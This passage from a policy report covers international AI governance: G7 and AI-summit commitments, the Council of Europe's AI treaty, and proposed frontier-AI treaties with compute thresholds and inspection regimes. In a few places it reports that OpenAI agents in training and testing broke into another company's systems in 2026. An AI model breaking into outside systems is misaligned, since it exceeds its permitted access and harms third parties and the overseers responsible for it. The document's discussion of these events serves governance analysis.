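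At Évian, leaders and executives talked about regulation, networks and infrastructure, and the wider AI discussions also covered incident sharing and supply chain security. The leaders' written commitments were mostly about children. They promised safety by design, age-appropriate systems and joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They did not mention the G7's own Hiroshima AI Process in their texts, although officials had updated its reporting framework only a month earlier.

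Kirton's research group at the University of Toronto scores whether G7 members do what they promise at summits, which critics often doubt. It puts their compliance with past commitments on AI and related subjects at 74%. For the commitments made in 2025 on AI, quantum computing and other digital matters, the average was 91%, and the United States scored 84%. Governments tend to promise things they already intend to do, so a high score doesn't prove that a summit changed anything. But it suggests that voluntary commitments can be worth having if they are specific enough to score.

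### Did the summits abandon safety?

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the Paris summit had almost removed risk from the discussion. Alanoca and Okolo thought the Delhi summit continued this shift, with governments moving further from safety and regulation towards innovation and promoting national companies. The summit declarations support these views, since the Bletchley and Delhi texts differ so much that someone who read only those two might not guess they belong to the same series.

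Organisers can reply that a broad agenda kept governments coming to the summits, just as an interest in development brought most of them to the UN Dialogue. In their 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues acknowledged that a narrow focus on safety could seem too negative, and that including AI's benefits could attract more participants. Delhi drew far more countries than Bletchley, and both governments that had refused to sign in Paris signed in Delhi.

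The record fits this argument only in part. Paris also had a broad agenda, and the American and British governments still refused to sign. Both signed in Delhi, but the declaration committed them to so little that this is not strong evidence of cooperation on safety. A stricter host probably could not have repeated Bletchley in 2025. The Times reported that American officials would not accept any reference to existential risk in the Paris statement, so a French text modelled on the Bletchley Declaration might also have lost the American signature, though for a different reason. Hosts made choices of their own, but they were also responding to a change in politics.

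Covering so many topics may have harmed the agenda more than the declarations. France could have published its general statement and still given company frameworks a proper session. The deadline set in Seoul for those frameworks was the French summit, and companies that had missed it would have had to explain why to ministers.

Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted safety to have its own, smaller process. He argued that a combined summit would produce weak compromises on everything, and that the United States would find it easier to support rules limited to the most advanced models. Events in 2026 partly support his view. The September call for control of frontier models and the November Paris declaration with OpenAI and Anthropic both came from groups of governments outside the main summit series. But the United States did not sign the September call, so a narrow subject has not been enough to win American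 support.

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a July 2026 briefing from the Oxford Martin School, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues welcome the growth in participation at Paris and Delhi. They also think that informal rules, host-driven agendas and improvised secretariats limit what the series can achieve over time. They renew their 2025 proposal to keep a single series but divide it into two tracks, so that wider public engagement does not displace sustained work on frontier AI.

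In the 2025 memo, the first track would deal with advanced AI. Its possible members were 15 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, with the leading companies perhaps as observers. These governments would set their own agenda and keep it from one summit to the next. The host would run the second track, on AI in the public interest, and invite many more countries. The past, present and future hosts would coordinate, a small permanent team would keep records, and technical meetings between summits would check progress on earlier promises.

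This two-track plan is better than trying to satisfy everyone with one declaration. It would have provided a place to continue work on the thresholds promised in Seoul after France changed the summit's focus. But hosts would have to give up some control, and leaders agree to host partly because of that control. The 2025 memo acknowledges this. Unless the United States and China both took part, the first track could do little more than compare tests and prepare standards. Countries left in the second track could also reasonably complain that they were discussing the benefits of AI while others decided how much risk everybody would bear.

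Switzerland could try some of this when it hosts the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the UN's Dialogue in New York. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and one of the two priorities is the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN for ten years, is leading the preparations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and says that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, and Japan has expressed interest in a later summit, Swissinfo (2026) reported.

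Swiss officials have discussed how to give the series more continuity without duplicating the UN Dialogue. Participants at a workshop they co-hosted in May 2026 asked for a public register of summit commitments, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). They wanted each commitment to have a named person or organisation responsible for it, a timetable and some independent monitoring. Switzerland could set up the register without waiting for agreement on two tracks. The first entries could be the risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul and the safety frameworks that eight companies had still not published at the end of 2025.

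## What does the Council of Europe's AI treaty require?

A treaty is legally binding, whereas the contents of such a register would not be. The first international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation that is separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). More than two years later, the convention is still not in force.

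### Five years from first study to signature

The Council's ministers set up a committee in September 2019 to study whether AI needed a treaty. The committee recommended one in December 2020, and a successor committee began work on the text in 2022. European Commission officials then deliberately slowed the talks, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews. The EU was still writing its own AI Act and did not want the treaty to conflict with it. Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023, and ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

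Eleven states from outside the Council took part in the negotiations: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The EU also took part, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. China, India and the African states did not take part. Hoxtell found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks, and that the Biden administration saw a treaty among democracies as useful in its rivalry with China.

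### Duties for governments

The treaty's obligations fall on governments, so it would affect companies only through national law or policy. Governments must ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life, from design to retirement. The treaty creates no new human rights. According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, the drafters wanted to help governments apply their existing obligations to AI. For example, a government that may not discriminate when it pays benefits must also make sure that its software does not discriminate.

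Governments must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce threats to these values. Assessment must continue throughout a system's life, with monitoring and written records. "Where appropriate", governments must also require tests before a system's first use and after significant changes. They must consider whether any uses of AI need a ban or moratorium. The Council of Europe describes this on its website as a possibility of setting "red lines", but each government decides whether to set any.

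The treaty also sets duties on transparency and remedies. If a ministry uses AI to reject a woman's claim for disability benefit, for example, it should have documented how the system works and how the ministry used it. She should be able to get enough of this information to contest the decision, and she should be able to complain to a competent authority. If she dealt with a chatbot, she should normally have been told that it was not a human.

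A government can satisfy many of these duties without changing anything. The treaty repeatedly requires states to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws may be enough. Under the explanatory report, non-binding guidance can also count as a measure.

### The choice over private companies

The treaty's full duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. The state must declare whether it will apply the full duties to them or take "other appropriate measures". Those measures can be voluntary, so a government could try to meet a legally binding obligation by supporting a code of conduct that companies don't have to follow.

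Three parties or signatories had declared how they would apply the treaty to private companies by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government database Overheid.nl (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Norway will apply the treaty's full duties to companies, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures instead. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan had not made a declaration, and they can wait until they ratify the treaty to do so.

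States also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although these activities must still comply with other international law. The treaty does cover ordinary police work and the civilian use of systems that also have security uses.

The treaty does not cover national defence. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that negotiating the treaty in the Council of Europe affected its scope, and defence is a clear example. The Council's founding statute excludes defence from its work, and the treaty's drafters copied that wording. States that want a treaty on military AI will therefore have to negotiate it elsewhere.

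### A company training a frontier model

Suppose the treaty is in force, Norway has ratified it, and a private company is training a frontier model there. This is a favourable case because Norway has promised to apply the treaty's full duties to companies.

| What the company does | What the treaty requires of Norway |
|---|---|
| Trains the model and tests it internally | Usually no controls, because research and development is exempt |
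| Runs tests that could interfere with human rights | The full duties |
| Releases the model to the public | The full duties, including testing before first use where appropriate |
| Runs it for a ministry that decides on benefits | The full duties, which no party can replace with weaker measures |
| Runs it for an intelligence service | Nothing under this treaty if the work protects national security |
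| Runs it for the armed forces | Nothing under this treaty if the work concerns national defence |

The first row matters most for frontier safety. If a company trained a model with dangerous abilities, the treaty would not normally oblige Norway to examine it until the company was ready to make it available. It is also unclear whether a model counts as available once the company's own staff use it. That could matter a great deal, because an agent can cause harm from inside a company before any customer has access.

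The exception for risky tests might cover an incident like the one at OpenAI in 2026, when agents in training and testing broke into another company's systems. A government could argue that the tests had put people's private data at risk. But this argument would be much easier to make after the break-in than before it, and a rule that applies only once someone has noticed the danger does little to prevent accidents.

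The treaty requires governments to exchange, "as appropriate", relevant information about AI's effects on human rights, including risks that arise in laboratory research. This comes close to the incident sharing that UN members left out of the Global Dialogue. However, the treaty does not specifically require companies to tell their governments what went wrong, which is an essential step in sharing incidents.

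Once the company releases the model, the duties also cover its design and development, according to the explanatory report. A Norwegian regulator could then ask how the company had trained and tested it. However, the duties concern risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the drafters did not mention frontier models, loss of control or biological weapons. A model that helped someone start an epidemic would clearly threaten the right to life, so Norway could cite the treaty when it demanded safeguards. But if Norway set no threshold for holding back such a model, it would be hard to prove that Norway had broken the treaty.

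The result would depend heavily on the country. In Ukraine, the company might face only a voluntary code. In the EU, the AI Act would apply with or without the treaty, and Hoxtell reports that EU officials expected compliance with the Act to satisfy the treaty too. The United States has not ratified the treaty, so the American government would have no obligations under it regarding a company in California.

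### Who would check compliance?

Each party must appoint one or more independent bodies to oversee compliance at home, and these bodies must have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. This is the treaty's strongest provision on verification, although a government could choose an existing regulator and then disagree with critics about what resources are necessary.

Representatives of all the parties would meet as a Conference of the Parties. Each party would report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and companies. The conference could discuss problems, make recommendations and propose changes to the treaty, but it would have no inspectors and could not fine anyone. Parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A party could leave with three to four months'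 notice.

People in the Council's member states can also take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights, but only for breaches of the European Convention on Human Rights. A breach of the AI treaty would not be enough by itself.

### Two ratifications, and five needed

The treaty must be ratified by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period.

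The EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina have ratified the treaty so far. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, according to *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly list from the Council of Europe's Treaty Office. The October list adds Bosnia and Herzegovina, which ratified on 28 October, and the November list records no new ratifications. The treaty still needs three more. At least two must come from Council member states, because three member states are required and the EU is not one. If the last ratification needed came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

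Some secondary accounts are badly wrong about the treaty's ratification and entry into force. An August 2025 update to Werner's (2024) article *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* stated that the treaty would enter into force that November and that Britain, France and Norway had ratified it. Nobody had ratified it at the time, and France has never signed it separately from the EU.

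The United States, Britain, the EU and seven others signed on the first day. Eleven more have signed since, from Montenegro in November 2024 to Albania in June 2026. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately. Of the Council's 19 other members, 15 have signed, but only Bosnia has ratified. Seven of the 15, including Bosnia, are candidates for EU membership and would have to adopt the AI Act anyway when they joined. The missing ratifications will probably be easiest to get from the other six.

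The EU ratified the treaty 20 months after signing it, although it already had a law that met the requirements. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported.

The United States looks unlikely to ratify the treaty. The Biden administration signed it four months before leaving office, and the Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI. A formal treaty also needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting. A state that has signed a treaty is expected not to defeat its purpose while deciding whether to ratify, but this is a much weaker obligation than carrying out the treaty.

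### What the exemptions bought

Commentators complained on the day the treaty was signed that it lacked enforcement and contained loopholes, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. Civil society groups, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, had warned during the talks that it could become a mere declaration of principles. They wanted independent oversight and explicit prohibitions. The final text includes a form of independent oversight at national level but does not prohibit any specific use of AI.

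Hoxtell describes the broad wording and the exemptions as concessions made to get many countries to join. American officials wanted to cover only governments' own use of AI, partly because Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. Canada, Japan and Britain also wanted flexibility. The European Commission and many EU governments accepted this because they cared more about attracting countries than about strict rules, and because the AI Act would still protect people in the EU. That was reasonable for them, but people elsewhere don't have the AI Act's protection.

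The treaty imposes modest duties and has very few parties so far. The United States, Canada, Japan and Britain all obtained the flexibility they wanted, but none has ratified the treaty. They may still do so, and a stricter text might not have attracted even their signatures.

The treaty's defenders can reply that a framework is meant to be a beginning. The preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues. The best precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which required no particular cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments added the cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol, which has been one of the most successful environmental agreements.

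Some ways of tightening the AI treaty are easier than others. Every party must accept an amendment, so a single government could block it. A separate protocol would bind only the states that joined it, which makes it a better way to add rules on frontier models, but it could take years. The Council opened a protocol modernising its data protection treaty in 2018, and Moldova ratified it only in May 2026. The quickest way is for a state to change its own declaration on private companies. This requires no one else's approval, so Ukraine could move to the full duties at any time, but Norway could also move away from them.

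Membership could grow as well. The Council's cybercrime convention dates from 2001 and still attracts distant countries, with Papua New Guinea, Seychelles and Kazakhstan all joining in 2026. States that did not help negotiate the AI treaty, such as China, cannot join until it is in force, and then only if every party agrees to invite them.

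## What would a treaty on the most capable AI systems need to contain?

A treaty meant to prevent accidents with frontier models would probably need to set a threshold at which a developer must stop and give someone the power to inspect data centres. The Council of Europe's treaty does neither. Governments have not begun negotiating a treaty that would, but researchers have worked out several designs, which differ mainly in how much AI development they would allow.

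The strictest and most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders argue that building AI far smarter than humans with current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of such AI, perhaps for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a similar moratorium, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

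A second design is an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an international AI agency that would develop safeguard standards, share the benefits of AI, and monitor and inspect data centres.

A third possibility is a narrow accord on testing or incidents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test how much a frontier model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk were unmanageable, developers would have to reduce it before releasing the model widely. Governments could also promise to warn one another about serious incidents.

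Only the MIRI design exists as a full draft. The other two columns below fill the gaps with the most likely choices.

| | MIRI draft | Inspection agency | Narrow accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered | Training, chips and some research | The largest computing clusters | Frontier models before wide release; serious incidents |
| What is forbidden or licensed | Large training runs banned, medium ones licensed | Development allowed under common standards | Wide release without tests; failure to report |
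| Who inspects | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | The agency's own staff | National testers, who share results |
| After a breach | Extra controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | A report to members or the Security Council | Talks between governments |
| Who updates the terms | The United States and China | The agency's board | A committee of experts |
| Non-members | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment | Less access to shared benefits | No duties, but they may receive warnings |

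### What to cover and what to forbid

Scher and colleagues would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They would have preferred to limit what the model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only approved techniques. Smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

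This ban would set its limit below the size of training runs that developers have already completed. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. Many of them are open-weight, so the draft has a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models.

Governments would also ban research that makes training much more efficient or lets people train large models on small, scattered clusters. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think better algorithms would otherwise undo the limit on computing. Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, could continue. The research ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

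An international agency would be better suited to licensing AI development than to halting it. National regulators could decide which companies may train the largest models, while the agency checked that every member country applied the same standards. In a looser version, similar to the system in civil aviation, the agency would audit only the regulators, which would oversee the companies.

A testing accord would not restrict training. Governments would still have to agree on the tests and the pass mark, and a model can do damage from inside a company before release, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. A duty to report incidents would help with damage before release, and nuclear safety offers a good precedent. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to warn others promptly about a nuclear accident that could affect them.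 It entered into force a month later. Governments agreed quickly partly because the convention did not require any state to give up a reactor. An AI version would have to define a reportable incident, set a deadline for reporting and require companies to tell their own governments first.

### Breaches, updates and outsiders

Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, could then demand more monitoring, require the government to give up chips, or call for sanctions.

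In a serious dispute between the two leading countries, the draft treaty would offer very few steps between a complaint and an attack. The Council decides by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself, and even an inspection on its own territory. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to watch the other. It also lets any member take "protective actions" without the Council's approval if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence. These could include cyber sabotage or military strikes on data centres.

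Members could also take such actions against states that never joined, even though the treaty would not bind those states. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers would not extend it to training a model.

The treaty's terms would need frequent updating because AI changes quickly. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Those two countries could also amend the whole treaty together, while other members could only make recommendations. This is much faster than amending an ordinary treaty, but some 190 governments would have to accept rules that two others can rewrite. A better arrangement might let experts adjust numerical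 limits quickly and require a wider vote for new duties.

Only members would get AI chips, which gives other countries a practical reason to join. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and either surrender its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Taiwan, the home of the chipmaker TSMC, probably could not join as a state, but Scher and colleagues point to the special arrangement with Taiwan and the United States under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

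### Verification, from declarations to spies

Inspectors would have to check that the owners of known data centres were using them as they claimed, and that nobody was running a secret one.

The first step would be for governments to declare where AI chips are. The MIRI draft gives them 120 days to list every cluster larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent, with the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of its chips. They would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Governments could already require this reporting by law. New chips are fairly easy to track because few factories make them, but tracing those already sold means going through sales records, interviewing technicians and sometimes investigating smugglers.

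Next, inspectors would visit the declared sites and count the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as possible now, although they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. Cameras and jointly guarded gates could cover the time between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of the gates as highly feasible within two years, largely using the fences and cameras that data centres already have. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could examine only a few randomly chosen racks for tampering. If a member suspected an undeclared site, the MIRI draft would allow a challenge inspection. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

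The difficulty comes after the inspectors have counted the chips, because a chip looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to tell the difference:

- security features in the chip could record what it does
- devices on the network could intercept the data that chips exchange
- sensors could measure electricity use, and inspectors could rerun part of the declared work to see whether it matched

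None of these is ready for a treaty between rivals. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a determined government could probably get around all three until researchers made substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a device that would capture a cluster's network traffic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 during training, ordinary use and non-AI work. The researchers also hid episodes of training inside declared ordinary use. This is the right kind of test, but a real data centre has thousands of chips and an owner who may be trying to deceive the inspectors.

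Scher and colleagues estimate that secure features on chips are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors could use cruder methods, such as allowing only slow cables between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange much more data than running one does, so slow cables would make large-scale training impractical. This method works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, because much of the work consists of running the model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the MIRI draft would require the owner to switch them off.

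People can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement. A secret project would need engineers, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. Their draft would offer whistleblowers asylum and bar governments from punishing them. But nobody knows how well this would work against a state that picked a small, loyal team and watched its members' families.

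National intelligence agencies would search for secret sites with satellites, intercepted communications and informants. They already do such work, and the IAEA has relied on their information about Iran and North Korea. But a government may refuse to show its evidence, and other members then have to take its word.

A treaty would also have to settle what inspectors may tell others. In 2026 Anthropic gave outside assessors extensive access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. To avoid helping its competitors, it then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An inspector from a rival country would raise far greater worries, so negotiators would need to agree in advance which findings must reach all members.

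### A limit that loses its meaning

A fixed limit on training operations would weaken every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models across many tests and estimates that the computing needed for the same result falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to produce today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ operations after *t* years.

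| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 100-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | about 11,700 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 1,950 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 325 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | about 54 |

The last column is based on the same assumptions Scher and colleagues use, that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their theoretical speed. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 such chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. On these figures, a project that inspectors could find today would be hard to find within two or three years. Newer, faster chips would further reduce the number it needs.

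Lowering the limit helps for only a limited time. If the computation needed for the same ability falls sixfold a year, it would drop below a limit of 10²⁵ after about 15 months and below MIRI's 10²⁴ after about two years and seven months. Scher and colleagues assumed an older estimate of threefold a year, which would give them more than four years. Their proposed research ban is meant to slow this decline, so the limit depends heavily on the ban.

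The exact dates are uncertain because the sixfold rate is an average, and a single discovery can bring several years' progress at once. Progress may also have sped up since researchers made the estimate. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that a measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also improve this measure, so the finding doesn't directly show how much less computing is needed, but it gives no reason to think the sixfold rate is too high.

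Some frontier models already fall below the most familiar limit, 10²⁶ training operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than this to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for treaties that rely on monitoring computing. Another user rightly replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, but a treaty with this limit would still miss models it would be meant to cover.

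Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left the incident at Hugging Face outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

### What else could a treaty measure?

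One candidate is pretraining loss, the measure that Cotra and Denain examined. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks using loss is much better than counting operations, because loss would reflect gains in efficiency.

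However, loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

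Companies could also cheat to get around a limit on pre-training loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think such a limit would be useful alongside other measures.

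An agreement could also cap the share of computing power that a company uses to make its models more capable. Dean and Larsen's (2026) *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* describes how companies could log all their computing and publish this share after an audit. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but estimate that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capability research, and companies could keep disputing those decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests also tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents.

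Tests of dangerous abilities measure most directly what governments care about, but they can be run only once a model exists, so they can't replace checks during training.

A sensible treaty would use computing power to decide which companies to inspect, and other measures to decide what those companies may do. It could apply to any company that controls, say, 10,000 advanced chips, however few it uses for a particular model. Training more efficiently would not exempt a company, because inspectors would count the chips it controls. The company would have to open its training to inspection and pass tests before using a model widely, including among its own staff. These rules would cover today's leading developers but not a small group that matched them two years later with fewer chips. No proposal has a convincing way to cover such groups without controlling research.

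### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

The IAEA checks compliance with the ban on spreading nuclear weapons, but the ban itself is in a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains. People often overlook this distinction when they speak of an "IAEA for AI". An AI agency would likewise need a set of rules to check compliance against.

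The IAEA's inspectors monitor more than 700 declared facilities. They compare a country's records with the material they find, take samples, and use over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The agency's powers are weaker where a country has declared nothing. In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspect sites, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The agency can report a breach to the Security Council but can't punish anyone, so an AI agency with the same powers could do little about a breach by the United States or China, which both have a veto there.

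The International Atomic Energy Agency also took a long time to build. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it started work in 1957. Its first inspections, in the early 1960s, covered only particular reactors and materials. Inspectors began to cover all of a country's nuclear material in the 1970s, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty and nearly two decades after Eisenhower's speech. If the computing needed for a given AI ability kept falling sixfold a year, it would fall more than a millionfold in eight years. The trend may well not last that long, but a treaty on AI could not wait for it to end.

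Arms control has sometimes moved faster. The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory for decades, then accepted them in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors arrived within seven months of the signing. By then the two countries had negotiated for years, and they already had the experts and knew what a missile looked like. Governments could prepare similarly for AI by training inspectors and testing methods in a few volunteer data centres before they agree on any limits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal for the United States and China to negotiate an initial AI agency by 2028. That seems possible for a small office, but not for one that can verify how thousands of chips are being used.

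The biggest difference is in what inspectors can measure. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and better software will not greatly reduce that amount. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds no equivalent for AI capabilities and warns that copying the agency without solving this problem would reproduce its form without the knowledge that makes it work. Advanced chips are the nearest substitute, because they are scarce, expensive and hard to make. But anyone with a copy of a trained model can carry it out of the building on a few drives, and inspectors would not detect this by counting chips.

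The political bargain would also differ from the nuclear one. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in exchange for civilian nuclear technology, and many still resent that the five permanent members of the Security Council kept their weapons. An AI treaty could offer chips and access to models in exchange for inspections. It would be fairer than the nuclear arrangement if the United States and China accepted the same inspections as everyone else.

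Scholars have increasingly looked to combine features of existing international bodies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals that would borrow different functions from the IAEA, the climate panel and the aviation agency. Where formal verification is too hard, the studies it covers draw other lessons from the Cold War, such as building confidence through openness and regular contact between experts.

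### Secret projects, concentrated power and lost benefits

Critics of a strict treaty fear that some countries would secretly continue after others stopped. Scher and colleagues reply that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and many people, so inspections, spies and whistleblowers would together make a secret project risky. This is a good answer for very large projects today, but it gets worse as algorithms improve, and they warn that delay would make verification harder. The danger also depends on how much a government would gain by cheating. Secretly breaking a halt might win it a decisive lead, whereas secretly skipping a safety test would gain it much less, so a narrow accord can work with weaker verification.

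Others worry about the power the MIRI draft would give governments. It would put chips under supervision in declared facilities, track researchers and give two governments control over the rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse this power, but argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. That comparison is reasonable for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it doesn't justify denying India or Brazil a vote. Baker and colleagues suggest safeguards that any treaty could use, such as monitoring only large-scale computing, protecting confidential data and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Adding seats to the Council would also help, though under the draft's consensus rule each new member could block decisions.

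A halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI, perhaps including new medical treatments. The MIRI draft would let existing models stay in use and allow its technical body to exempt safe applications, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, from the training limits. But general-purpose models often help in fields their developers did not have in mind, and a list of exemptions can't anticipate those uses. The authors accept this loss because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably reject the halt and still support mandatory testing, which would delay only the models that fail.

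## What do governments disagree about?

Every treaty design for the most capable AI systems depends on American support. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the UN's Scientific Panel, which is far more modest than a treaty and is not allowed to recommend rules.

### Does the UN have a mandate over AI?

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The Assembly often makes appointments without a vote, and at the same meeting it chose two members of a UN inspection body that way, one of them an American.

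The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

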